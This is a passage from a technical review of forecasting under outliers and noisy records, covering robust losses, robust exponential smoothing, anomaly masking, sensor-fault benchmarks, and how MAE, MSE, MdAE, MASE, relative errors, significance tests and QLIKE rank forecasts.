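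Squared error did slightly better than absolute error on the electricity data with 10% Gaussian anomalies, both in the main experiment and when Cheng and colleagues averaged three new runs. With 30% anomalies, absolute error did better in the main experiment (0.210 against 0.227) but worse in the repeat (0.210 against 0.192). Switching to absolute error therefore may not help when false records are as likely to be too high as too low.

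Filtering drops windows that end in a real spike as readily as those that end in an error, so the model trains on few examples of what follows a spike. It also does nothing about false records that arrive after training. To handle these, Cheng and colleagues replace the last input with the trend value if the two are too far apart. With Gaussian anomalies in 5% of the test inputs, this gave an MAE of 0.190, compared with 0.258 for plain absolute-error training. With missing-type anomalies, the improvement was smaller (0.302 compared with 0.313), probably because a placeholder equal to the series average often lies close to the trend.

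### Robust exponential smoothing

Many businesses forecast with exponential smoothing, which updates a running level ℓ after each record:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁).

In simple exponential smoothing, the level is the next forecast. If the level is 12 and the smoothing weight α is 0.3, a false record of 140 raises it to 50.4. After five more records of 12, it is still 18.5. *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells* (2017) points out that a robust loss cannot fix this. Ignoring the error on one day leaves the false record in the level, where it causes errors on the following days.

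A smaller α makes the forecast less sensitive to outliers but slower to follow real changes. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) illustrates this with series from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), a public collection with labelled outliers. The paper addresses the problem by combining smoothing and outlier detection in a single optimisation problem, whose solution determines which records to correct.

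A simpler method, which Gelper and colleagues published in 2009, clips each record before using it to update the level. *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (2021) gives the formulas. If a record differs from its forecast by more than k times the usual forecast error σ̂, the method moves it to that distance from the forecast. With a forecast of 12, σ̂ = 1.5 and k = 2, the 140 becomes 15, and the level rises only to 12.9. The method also limits how much one record can raise σ̂, so that an outlier does not widen the limits for the next one.

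This protection also slows the response to lasting changes. If demand rises permanently from 12 to 20, the level goes up by 0.9 on the first day instead of 2.4. A forecaster who knows about a planned price cut or a new store should reset the level by hand.

### Replacing or masking suspicious records

Detect-and-replace pipelines take more work. In the version that Connor, Martin and Atlas proposed in 1994, the forecaster trains a model on the stored series, replaces each value that is far from the model's forecast with that forecast, and then trains a new model on the modified series.

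One difficulty is that the false records have already influenced the model used to detect them. A false input can also make the next record look wrong. If the forecast rises after the false 140, the correct 15 that follows seems far too low. Replacing each flagged record before forecasting the next one avoids this, but an incorrect replacement then becomes an input.

Cheng and colleagues compared two such pipelines with RobustTSF. On the traffic data with 30% missing-type anomalies, the pipeline that replaces records as it goes had an MAE of 0.233, slightly better than RobustTSF's 0.243, though it was worse after the final training pass (0.285 against 0.250). On the electricity data with 30% constant anomalies, both pipelines did worse than simply training on absolute error. When the anomalies were placeholders, results depended heavily on the detection threshold. Cheng and colleagues chose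 the best threshold for each type of anomaly, so a forecaster who doesn't know the type could expect worse results.

Some recent models can mask a suspicious record, treating it as unobserved, so the forecaster doesn't need to invent a replacement. *t₀* (2026) tests this on three foundation models, large models pretrained on many series and used without further training, by hiding between 10% and 75% of the input records, either at scattered points or in continuous blocks. Scattered gaps did more harm than blocks at every rate. The models read records in short groups called patches, and scattered gaps affect every patch, while blocks leave most of them complete. Forecasts for many high-frequency operational series lost almost no accuracy. On a series of COVID-19 deaths, however, hiding 75% of the records at scattered points made the forecast error 4.4 to 6.5 times as large. Masking is therefore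 a good option for occasional errors in a long series, but risky when the history is short.

Nixtla, a forecasting software company, suggests dropout as another protection for neural networks. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Nixtla's tutorial recommends dropout for outliers in lagged inputs and the Huber loss for outliers in targets, but it does not measure the effect of dropout separately.

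### Telling brief anomalies from lasting ones

All these methods discount surprising records, which is wrong if a record marks the start of a lasting change. The review *Forecasting* (2020) credits a 1972 paper by Fox with distinguishing additive outliers, which affect a single record, from innovation outliers, whose effects continue through the series.

Ekstrand and colleagues try to teach a neural network to ignore disturbances that affect only its inputs and to follow those that continue into the target. Their method, Co-TSFA, makes altered copies of each training example. In some copies, an artificial disturbance affects only the inputs. In others, it starts late in the input window and continues into the target. An extra term in the training loss penalises any mismatch between how much the target changed and how much the network's internal representation of the inputs changed.

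They tested Co-TSFA on real cash withdrawals from Swedish ATMs, adding artificial anomalies drawn from a curve fitted to one real event. Across six network designs, the method changed the MAE by −2.9% to +1.9% when the disturbance was only in the inputs, and by −7.3% to 0% when it continued into the future. These gains are modest for a method that needs several altered copies of every example.

The comparison with RobustTSF on the traffic data looks much more favourable to Co-TSFA. With clean training data and disturbances that continued into the future, Co-TSFA had an MAE of 0.21 and RobustTSF 0.86. But Co-TSFA had been trained on disturbances of the same shape, and it was also more accurate on clean data (0.155 against 0.193), so its underlying network may account for some of the difference. RobustTSF did better when the test data had Gaussian spikes, and also when the spikes were in the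 training data and the test data were clean. In the latter case, at a 30% spike rate, its MAE was 0.196 and Co-TSFA's was 0.354. Co-TSFA trains on squared error and does not filter its training windows, so it is not a substitute for cleaning them.

### Faults that arrive after training

Two benchmarks from 2026 corrupt the inputs of trained models and score the forecasts against the true outcomes. One of them, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), simulates eight faults on four real datasets, including spikes, drift, stuck sensors and missing data. It measures how much each model's MSE rises under its worst fault. Training with an adaptive robust loss, which adjusts its shape to the errors, did not reliably reduce this rise on any of the datasets. This is unsurprising because the loss affects how a model learns from targets and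 does not stop a trained model from reacting to a bad input.

Training on deliberately disturbed inputs worked better, but only for some faults. It reduced the rise in error on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where random noise tended to do the most damage, but gave no clear benefit on the road-traffic data, where stuck sensors and missing data mattered more. Rescaling each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, a popular technique, made models more sensitive to faults on all four datasets. Using the median instead would help against a single spike but not against drift, which shifts the whole window.

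Accuracy on clean data did not reveal these weaknesses. Windmann and colleagues trained the same network design three times on the air-quality data, and all three models had a clean-data MSE between 0.330 and 0.338. Under each model's worst fault, the error rose by about 35% for two of them and more than tripled for the third, whose worst fault was a one-hour spike.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that brief local shocks raised the typical error by at most 18% for any model. When the history switched to a new pattern and lost some records around the switch, the typical error of most models rose more than a hundredfold, and foundation models did worst. However, the benchmark scores every forecast against the original future, without the switch. It therefore heavily penalizes models that correctly follow a lasting change and favors models that give little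 weight to recent records. The results show how strongly a model reacts to its inputs, but whether a strong reaction is a fault depends on whether the change is real.

There is less evidence from naturally occurring anomalies. Cheng and colleagues report that RobustTSF also had the lowest error on cloud-computing records from NAB, which contain real anomalies, although according to their list of datasets they added artificial ones there too. *ModelRadar* (2025) scores forecasts separately on normal and anomalous observations. A neural network called NHITS was the most accurate on normal observations, but several other models, including exponential smoothing, did better on anomalous ones. These scores measure how well models forecast anomalous values, not how well they forecast from inputs that contain them.

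Windmann and colleagues advise testing a model on recorded faults from the system where it will run. A forecaster who has kept both the uncorrected and corrected records can easily do this by giving the model the uncorrected history and scoring its forecasts against the corrected outcomes.

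## Choosing the error metric for point forecasts

The records used to score forecasts may still contain outliers. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) compares four surveys of practitioners from 1982 to 2007, in which the most popular metrics were the MSE or its root, the MAE and the MAPE. All three are averages, so one false record can dominate any of them. The MdAE does not have this weakness, which is an advantage with noisy records. However, people mostly use a metric to choose between forecasts, and a false record does not affect that choice if it adds the same amount to every forecast's score.

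### Score levels and score gaps

Take two forecasts, a and b, and a record y. The distance from y to a cannot exceed the distance from y to b plus the distance between a and b, and the same holds with a and b swapped. The difference between their absolute errors therefore stays within fixed limits:

−|a − b| ≤ |y − a| − |y − b| ≤ |a − b|.

Under absolute error, a single record adds at most |a − b| to the gap between two forecasts' total errors, however wrong the record is, where a and b are the two forecasts of that record. Replacing a correct record with a false one can change the gap by up to 2|a − b|, which happens when the two records favour opposite forecasts by the full |a − b|. Under the pinball loss for quantile q, a single record adds at most |a − b| times the larger of q and 1 − q.

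For squared error, the difference is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = 2(b − a)(y − (a + b)/2),

which grows without limit as y moves away from the midpoint of the two forecasts.

Suppose the true value is 10 on each of ten days, but someone records the last value as 1,000. One forecaster predicts 10 every day, and another predicts 12 every day.

| Metric | Forecast 10, correct records | Forecast 12, correct records | Forecast 10, stored records | Forecast 12, stored records |
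|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100.6 |
| MSE | 0 | 4 | 98,010 | 97,618 |
| MdAE | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The false record raises both MAEs to about 100, but the forecast of 10 still has the lower MAE, by 1.6 instead of 2.0. The MSE, however, is now lower for the forecast of 12, even though that forecast is worse. Any false value above 20 has this effect, not just one as large as 1,000. The RMSE always ranks forecasts in the same order as the MSE.

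Switching to another score that is consistent for the mean would not help. The φ(y) term in the general formula for these scores cancels when one forecast's score is subtracted from another's, leaving a straight line in y with slope φ′(b) − φ′(a). This slope is not zero when the score is strictly consistent and the forecasts differ. With φ(x) = x log x, the order in the example also reverses once the false value exceeds about 20.

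Although the MAE ranks the forecasts correctly here, it badly understates the difference between them. On the stored records, the forecast of 10 reduces the MAE by only 1.6%, even though it is exactly right every day. Percentage improvements in MAE are therefore hard to interpret when a few records dominate the total.

The order of two forecasts can also change if enough false records lie on the same side. Suppose daily sales are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. On correct records, the expected MAE is 15.96 for a forecast of 100 and 17.91 for a forecast of 110. On a false record far above the rest, the absolute error is 10 units smaller for the forecast of 110, so that forecast gets the lower MAE once about 16% of the records are false in this way. For forecasts of 100 and 102, which are closer in quality, 4% is enough. With squared error and false values of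 1,000, the forecast of 110 would score lower than the forecast of 100 if more than one record in 180 were false.

### The forecast with the lowest MdAE

The MdAE is more robust than the MAE in this example. A record far above both forecasts counts only as one large error for each, no matter which forecast is slightly closer to it. With 20% of the records false and far too high, the MdAE is 17.7 for the forecast of 100 and 20.0 for the forecast of 110, so the better forecast still has the lower error. The false records do raise the MdAE somewhat, since the forecast of 100 has an MdAE of 13.5 on correct records.

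The forecast with the lowest MdAE is the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half of the probability, because the MdAE of a forecast c is half the length of the interval centred on c that holds half of the probability. This midpoint need not be the median or the mean, which is the drawback of the MdAE both as a metric and as a training loss.

Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The density is highest at 0 and falls steadily, so the shortest interval containing half the probability runs from 0 to the median, ln 2 or about 0.69. Its midpoint is about 0.35, which is half the median and about a third of the mean.

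| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (mean) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.69 (median) | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.35 (midpoint of the shortest half) | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Each of the three forecasts is best on one metric. Someone who chose among them by MdAE and then used that forecast to plan for the total waiting time would allow about a third of the time needed. On symmetric distributions with a single peak, the three forecasts are the same.

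Yet another forecast minimizes the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE). A forecast c has a percentage error of at most m when the outcome lies between c/(1 + m) and c/(1 − m). The best forecast is therefore determined by the interval from L to U that holds half of the probability and has the smallest ratio U/L. Setting L = c/(1 + m) and U = c/(1 − m) gives c = 2LU/(L + U). For a lognormal quantity with a median of 1 and σ = 1, L is 0.51, U is 1.96 and the best forecast is 0.81. This forecast is much less biased than the MAPE's best forecast of 0.37, but it is still less than half the mean of 1.65.

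### What the MdAE ignores

Neither metric depends on the size of the largest half of the errors. A forecaster who misses by 4 units on 51 days and by 500 on the other 49 has a lower MdAE than one who misses by 5 every day. This matters most when some situations are harder to forecast than others, since a model can forecast badly on weekends, holidays and cold spells and still have an excellent MdAE. If an item sells on only 40% of days, always forecasting zero gives a perfect MdAE of 0.

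The MdAE is also imprecise. When errors are normally distributed, estimating their scale to a given percentage accuracy takes about 2.4 times as many forecasts with the MdAE as with the MAE. If one method has a slightly lower MdAE than another over a few dozen forecasts, the difference may well be due to chance.

Squaring the errors before taking the median doesn't make the metric more sensitive to large errors, although the documentation of aeon's *median_squared_error* states that squaring makes it penalise them more than the MAE or MdAE does. With an odd number of errors, the median squared error is the square of the MdAE, so the two metrics rank forecasts identically. For errors of 1, 2 and 3, the MdAE is 2 and the median squared error is 4. If the 3 becomes 300, neither changes, while the MAE rises from 2 to 101.

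With an even number of errors, MdAE and median squared error can rank two forecasts differently, because the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle values. If the middle absolute errors are 3 and 3 for one forecast and 0 and 5 for another, the first has the higher MdAE (3 against 2.5) but the lower median squared error (9 against 12.5). Both metrics still depend only on the two middle errors, so the size of the largest errors has no effect.

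### Reversals in a runtime benchmark

*How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of predicting a computing job's running time before it starts. One of its datasets contains 121 jobs that train machine-learning models. The language model Qwen3.5-9B predicted each job's running time from a description, with either no examples or five earlier jobs and their measured times. Other methods learned from 465 earlier jobs.

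| Method | MAE | MAPE | MdAPE | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no examples | 1,294 s | 505% | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen, five examples | 736 s | 372% | 91% | 21% |
| Same prediction for every job | 487 s | 150% | 70% | 43% |
| Most similar earlier jobs, or LightGBM if there are none | 286 s | 56% | 22% | 80% |
| LightGBM, a decision-tree method | 237 s | 46% | 23% | 87% |

The five examples reduced Qwen's MAE and MAPE but raised its MdAPE. They apparently made its worst predictions less extreme and its typical prediction worse. Which version looks better depends on the metric, but neither is worth using, because predicting the median time of the earlier jobs for every new job gave lower errors on all three metrics. A prediction of zero seconds would have had a MAPE of 100%. The ranking of the last two rows also reverses between the medians, which differ slightly, and the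 means, which differ greatly.

Missing predictions can make a median error look even better. Used alone, the lookup of similar earlier jobs had the lowest MdAPE in the comparison, 15%, but that figure excludes the 41 of 121 jobs for which the lookup gave no prediction. Molakalapalli and colleagues count missing predictions as failures in the last column, where the lookup scored 54%.

In a smaller test with seven text-generation runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an MdAPE of 5.4% without examples. Its MAPE was 29.6%, and only four of its seven predictions were within a factor of two of the measured time. The median of seven errors is the fourth smallest, so the size of the three largest errors did not affect it.

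The metrics can also disagree without any extreme failures. On 42 runs of a different task, all the predictions were within a factor of two. A method that corrects a theoretical estimate had a lower MAE than a combination of two methods (2.75 against 5.47 milliseconds) and a lower MdAPE (6.8% against 8.6%), but the combination had a lower MAPE (12.1% against 14.5%).

The large errors in this benchmark probably come mostly from the predictions, not from false records, because an earlier cleaning step removed jobs whose times were too far from the median of similar jobs. The median error discounts large errors from either source, so here it discounts failures that a user would want to know about.

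### Hidden tails

A low median error, even when accurate, is weak evidence about the size of the largest errors. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) improved the instructions given to a language model by adding short pieces of text one at a time. On six benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, they fitted two types of curve to the model's early scores, extrapolated them to predict the scores after further additions, and compared the predictions with the actual scores.

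Both curves had a median error of 0.018 for predictions up to three additions ahead, and about 0.02 for four to eight. But the largest error was 0.43 for one curve and 2.1 for the other, more than twice the length of the scale. Both of these errors occurred when the curve was fitted to only five points. Spangher and colleagues conclude that their test supports a claim about the typical error but doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst case.

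They also wanted to use the curve's upper limit as a ceiling that later scores should rarely exceed. Absolute errors don't distinguish scores above the forecast from scores below it, so they checked this separately for one of the curves. Later scores exceeded the ceiling 27% of the time, compared with an intended 5%. This fell to 2.4% for predictions up to eight additions ahead when they required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far and fitted the curve to at least eight points.

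Zillow, an American property website, publishes the median percentage error of its automatic house valuations, measured against actual sale prices. The figures below date from July 2025.

| Homes | Median error | Off by more than 5% | Off by more than 10% | Off by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the market | 1.83% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Not on the market | 7.01% | 61.3% | 37.3% | 16.8% |

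If the errors were normal with the same medians, about 0.02% of valuations for homes on the market would be off by more than 10%. The actual share is about 200 times as high. For homes not on the market, about 5% of valuations would be off by more than 20%, and the actual share is about three times as high. Among these homes, Mississippi has a slightly lower median error than Massachusetts (6.94% against 6.99%), but 20% of its valuations are off by more than 20%, compared with 14% in Massachusetts.

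A median is still a reasonable choice for this purpose. Zillow says its valuations are not meant to predict the price in a sale between relatives or of part of a property, and a few such sales in the records could badly distort an average error. Zillow also publishes the shares of valuations within 5%, 10% and 20% of the sale price, which give a homeowner much of the information that the median leaves out.

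The errors that a median ignores can be the ones that affect the most people. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, criticises the MdAPE for being insensitive to large errors, and illustrates the weaknesses of the MAPE with invented population estimates for six areas of between 100 and 100,000 people. In the baseline, every estimate is off by 2%. In one alternative, the error rises to 3% in the largest area, falls to 1.7% in four others, and stays at 2% in the smallest. The MAPE falls from 2% to 1.97% and the MdAPE from 2% to 1.7%, but the average error rises from 554 to 687 people because the largest area has most of the population.

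Another alternative halves every error except the one in the area of 100 people, which rises from 2 people to 10. Those eight extra people raise the MAPE to 2.5%, while the MdAPE falls to 1% and the MAE roughly halves. Here the median keeps a large percentage error in a small area from outweighing the improvements elsewhere, but so does the MAE, which also gives the right answer for the first alternative.

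### Capping the errors

Some researchers limit the influence of large errors by capping them instead of taking a median. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates by language models and measures errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. The median error was 1.86, the mean 3.65 and the largest 142. The study therefore caps each error at 5 before computing the MAE.

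Unlike the MdAE, a capped MAE depends on how many forecasts have large errors, but not on how large those errors are. In the ten-day example, a cap of 50 gives a capped MAE of 5.0 for the forecast of 10 and 6.8 for the forecast of 12. The false record now adds the same amount to both.

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right cap depends on the scale of each series, and that capped errors estimate neither the mean nor the median. Scale matters less when errors are measured in orders of magnitude, because one cap can suit every question. The second objection still holds, because on skewed data the cap gives less weight to the long tail and can pull the best-scoring forecast below the median. A low cap also gives all large errors the same score, so a forecaster should choose the cap before seeing the results and report how many errors reach it.

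### Pooling errors across series

A retailer with thousands of products needs to combine their forecast errors into one figure. Botchkarev describes a metric as the result of three choices: how to measure the distance between a forecast and the recorded value, how to normalise that distance and how to aggregate the results. Outliers can enter the calculation at each step.

Without normalisation, the products with the largest values dominate the average error. This is sensible if all errors are in the same meaningful unit, such as dollars of sales. Otherwise, the forecaster needs to put the series on a common scale.

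Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for this. It divides each absolute error by the average change between consecutive records in the training data:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|,

where T is the number of training records. This average is the error of a naïve forecast, which repeats the last record. The MASE stays usable when some values are zero or negative, unlike percentage errors. Since the scale is fixed before the outcomes are known, the best forecast for any one series is still the median.

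A false record in the training data distorts the MASE scale. Suppose a series of 100 daily records changes by 2 units a day on average, and an error adds 990 to one record. Two of the 99 changes become about 990, and the scale rises from 2 to 22. Every method's MASE on that series is then one-eleventh of what it should be, so the series barely affects the pooled average. A stuck sensor repeats values, which shrinks the scale and gives the series too much weight. If the series never changes, the scale is zero. Forecasters should compute the scales from cleaned records and check the smallest and largest before averaging.

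A MASE of 1 is also a less natural benchmark than it seems. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the MASE's scale measures how hard it was to forecast one step ahead in the past. A good forecast for several steps ahead can therefore have a MASE well above 1, and so can any forecast made just before a sudden change in level.

Relative errors divide each forecast error by a benchmark's error at the same time step in the test data. The ratio is very large when the benchmark is almost exactly right. If the benchmark's error x has a positive density f near zero, the expected value of 1/|x| is infinite, because the integral of f(x)/|x| diverges near zero. Hyndman and Koehler therefore warn that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. Their median is finite, and under mild conditions their geometric mean is too, because the logarithm of |x| has a finite integral near zero.

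A safer approach is to compute the MAE of the method and of the benchmark on each series before taking their ratio, so that the denominator is zero only if the benchmark is exactly right at every step. Averaging these ratios across series with an arithmetic mean can make the ranking of methods depend on the benchmark. Suppose method A has MAEs of 1 and 2 on two series and method B has MAEs of 2 and 1. If the benchmark's MAEs are 1 and 2, the average ratio is 1 for A and 1.25 for B. If they are 2 and 1, the average ratio is 1.25 for A and 1 for B. The geometric mean gives a tie in both cases because the benchmark cancels out when the two methods are compared.

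The next table compares ways of pooling results from ten series. Method C's MAE is 0.9 times the benchmark's on nine series and ten times the benchmark's on the last, while method D's is 0.95 times the benchmark's on all ten.

| Aggregation | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.81 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Median ratio | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Share of series with the lower error | 90% | 10% |

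The median and the share of wins favour C, and would even if its last ratio were 1,000. Whether that is reasonable depends on why C did so badly on the last series. A false test record is an unlikely explanation, because it inflates the MAE of both the method and the benchmark and so pulls their ratio towards 1. In the ten-day example, the false record changes the ratio from 0 to 0.98. A ratio of 10 more often means that the method failed or that the benchmark was almost perfect.

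The geometric mean is most vulnerable to very small ratios. If a method has 0.001 times the benchmark's error on one series and 1.9 times on nine others, the geometric mean of these ratios is 0.89, so the method appears to improve on the benchmark despite doing worse on nine of the ten series. This can happen when one series is almost constant, for instance because of a long run of placeholders.

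The M3 forecasting competition, whose results appeared in 2000, used a variant of the MAPE, median relative errors, rankings and how often each method beat a benchmark. The later M5 competition on retail sales used a scaled RMSE, which suits sparse sales because a forecast of zero does not automatically score best. Two public benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, divide each model's error by that of a seasonal naïve forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios. They also publish average ranks or win rates, which show whether a few datasets account for a model's lead.

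### Testing whether a difference is real

A lower score may be due to chance. The best-known test for comparing two sets of forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. Its statistic is the difference between the two forecasts' losses, averaged over all time steps and divided by the standard error of that average. A value above about 2 or below about −2 suggests a real difference in average loss. Forecasts for several steps ahead overlap, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the standard error has to allow for this.

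The sign test counts how often each forecast was closer and ignores the size of the differences. If neither forecast is more likely to be closer, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

For the ten stored records, the tests give very different results.

| Test | Result for forecasts of 10 and 12 |
|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, squared error | Statistic of 0.99 in favour of 12 |
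| Diebold–Mariano, absolute error | Statistic of 4.0 in favour of 10 |
| Sign test | 10 is closer on 9 days out of 10, p = 0.02 |

The statistic is 0.99 because one difference, D, is so large that the other n − 1 are negligible. The average difference and its standard error are then both about D/n, so their ratio is close to 1. One huge false record therefore tends to hide a real difference in accuracy under squared error, rather than produce a significant result in the wrong direction. With absolute error, no single difference can exceed the distance between the forecasts. Ten records are too few for a serious test, but the same thing happens in longer series if the false value is large enough.

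The sign test is even less sensitive to outliers, but it compares how often each forecast has the lower loss, not their average losses. On skewed data, the median of the distribution is closer to the outcome at least half of the time when compared with any other constant forecast. For exponential waiting times with a mean of 1, a forecast of 0.69 is closer than a forecast of 1 in 57% of cases. With enough data, the median would be significantly better by the sign test, even if the user needed the mean. The test also favours a forecast that is slightly better on most days and much worse on the rest. When the differences in loss are normally distributed, the sign test needs about 1.6 times as many forecasts as a test of their mean for the same power.

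In real data from the runtime benchmark, giving Claude five examples made its prediction worse for 69 of the 121 training jobs, better for 49 and no different for three. With the ties left out and the jobs treated as independent, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The MAE also rose, from 157 to 173 seconds. This is weak evidence that the examples made the predictions less accurate.

Errors often can't be assumed to be independent. In the study with capped errors, each model answered each question about 350 times, so the analysis uses a bootstrap that recalculates the result on many random resamples of whole questions, not individual answers. A retailer can resample whole products in the same way, or whole weeks if one holiday affects every product.

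Comparing many methods also produces significant results by chance. Molakalapalli and colleagues report 95% intervals for all 78 pairs of 13 methods on 16 test cases, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, we would expect about four of the intervals to exclude zero. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by choosing the main comparison in advance.

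### What to report

The first figure in a report should be a consistent score for the quantity the user asked for. For a median, this is the MAE, or the MASE if the series have different scales. For a mean, the forecaster should report the squared error with and without the doubtful records, using an exclusion rule chosen before seeing the forecasts. If excluding those records changes which forecast scores better, we can't tell which is better until someone has checked the records. Excluding outliers does not correct for small errors in all of the records.

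The MdAE comes second, to describe the typical error, together with the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles of the absolute errors and the largest error. Coleman objects that a 90% quantile has much the same weakness as the median, since it does not reflect how large the worst tenth of the errors are, so a single upper quantile is not enough. With only 100 forecasts, the 99% quantile is practically the largest error, so it is more useful to list the few largest errors individually. The report should also give the number of forecasts and the share of cases in which a method gave no answer.

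If the MAE and the MdAE rank two forecasts differently, the largest errors usually show why. A recorded value that is badly wrong gives both forecasts a large error of nearly the same size. If only one forecast has a large error, the recorded value is probably correct and that forecast was bad.

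## Scoring forecasts when the recorded outcome is itself inexact

Leaving out doubtful records deals with gross errors, but sometimes every record is inexact, as with measurements of a country's economic output. Forecasters must then score forecasts against a proxy, a measured stand-in for the true outcome. A proxy is unbiased if its errors average zero given everything known when the forecast was made. If the proxy is unbiased but noisy, switching from squared to absolute error can turn a correct ranking of forecasts into a wrong one.

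### A perfect forecast with the higher absolute error

Suppose the true value is 10 every day, and an instrument's readings follow an exponential distribution with mean 10. The readings are correct on average, but half of them are below 6.93. The expected absolute error of a forecast c against these readings is c − 10 + 20e^(−c/10), and its expected squared error is 100 + (c − 10)².

| Forecast | Distance from the truth | Expected absolute error on the readings | Expected squared error on the readings |
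|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 6.93 | 109 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.36 | 100 |

Absolute error favours the forecast of 7, and collecting more readings only makes this wrong result more certain.

Squared error ranks the forecasts correctly because the difference between two squared errors is linear in the recorded outcome y, as the formula in the previous section shows. Noise in y that averages zero therefore raises both scores by 100 on average and leaves the average difference between them unchanged.

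For absolute error and two forecasts a < b, the difference is

E|Y − b| − E|Y − a| = ∫ₐᵇ (2F(z) − 1) dz,

where F(z) is the share of records at or below z. No true value lies below 10, so F is 0 between 7 and 10, and the forecast of 10 wins by 3. Among the readings, F rises from 0.50 at 7 to 0.63 at 10, so the forecast of 7 wins by 0.43.

### Patton's analysis of volatility forecasts

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in finance. A bank may forecast the variance σ² of tomorrow's return on a share to measure risk. Afterwards it can see the return r, but not the variance of the distribution that r came from. If returns average zero, r² is an unbiased but very noisy proxy for the variance.

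A few extreme days can dominate such comparisons, so many researchers replaced squared error with absolute or proportional error. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calculated which forecast h scores best under each common loss when r² stands in for the variance. The table gives these forecasts as multiples of the true variance. The last column uses a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme returns than the normal distribution.

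| Loss | Formula | Best forecast, normal returns | Best forecast, Student's t returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (r² − h)² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | log h + r²/h | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | (∣r∣ − √h)² | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Squared error of logarithms | (log r² − log h)² | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Absolute error | ∣r² − h∣ | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Absolute proportional error | ∣r²/h − 1∣ | 2.36 | 2.73 |
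| Squared proportional error | (r²/h − 1)² | 3.00 | 6.00 |

Under absolute error, the best-scoring forecast is less than half the true variance, for the same reason as in Gneiting's simulation. Under squared proportional error, it is at least three times the true variance. Patton argues that these distortions explain why volatility studies using several losses often reached conflicting rankings.

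Patton calls a loss "robust" if the expected loss ranks any two forecasts in the same order whether they are scored against the true variance or any unbiased proxy for it. He warns that the word has a different meaning in estimation theory, and that a loss that is robust in his sense will generally not resist outliers. Squared error is robust in Patton's sense but not in the sense that Huber and Hampel used, and the reverse is true of absolute error.

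### QLIKE beside squared error

Patton proves that, under some smoothness conditions, the robust losses are the Bregman functions, the scores that are consistent for the mean. Squared error is the only one that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast. QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, is the only one that depends solely on their ratio. Choosing φ(x) = −log x in the Bregman formula gives it in a form that is zero for a perfect forecast:

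S(x, y) = y/x − log(y/x) − 1.

QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. If the true value is 10, a forecast of 5 gives a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 20 gives a loss of 0.19. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of the true value to the forecast, a 20% miss counts equally in calm and turbulent periods, whereas under squared error the turbulent periods dominate. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes this as a partial solution to a few large observations dominating the score, but one that makes the score less robust to very small observations.

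Like other scores for the mean, QLIKE can rank a worse forecast above a better one because of a false record. In the earlier ten-day example, it ranks the forecast of 12 above the perfect one once the false record exceeds about 19, a slightly lower threshold than for squared error.

Two robust losses can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Over 2,500 days of IBM share returns, Patton compared a 60-day average of squared returns with RiskMetrics, which gives recent days more weight. RiskMetrics did better under QLIKE, and the difference was significant at the 5% level with proxies built from intraday returns, but only at the 10% level with squared daily returns. The 60-day average did better under squared error, though not significantly. Someone who considers only robust losses must therefore still decide which errors matter most.

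### Why median forecasts are not safe to rank

Patton assumed that the target was the variance. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, asked which targets allow forecasts to be compared safely using a proxy. They required the expected score difference between any two forecasts to be the same on any unbiased proxy as on the true outcome. They proved that, among strictly consistent scores, only Bregman functions meet this requirement, so the target has to be the mean. Patton's weaker requirement, that only the ranking stay the same, doesn't admit any other scores.

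No useful score can both keep comparisons between forecasts unchanged on average under all unbiased noise and limit the effect of a gross error. Suppose an instrument reads either u too high or v too low, with probabilities that make the average error zero. The expected difference between two forecasts' scores is unchanged only if its value at the truth y lies on the straight line between its values at y + u and y − v. If this holds for every u and v, the difference must be a straight line in y. That line is either flat, so the difference doesn't depend on the outcome, or unbounded, so a gross error can change the difference without limit.

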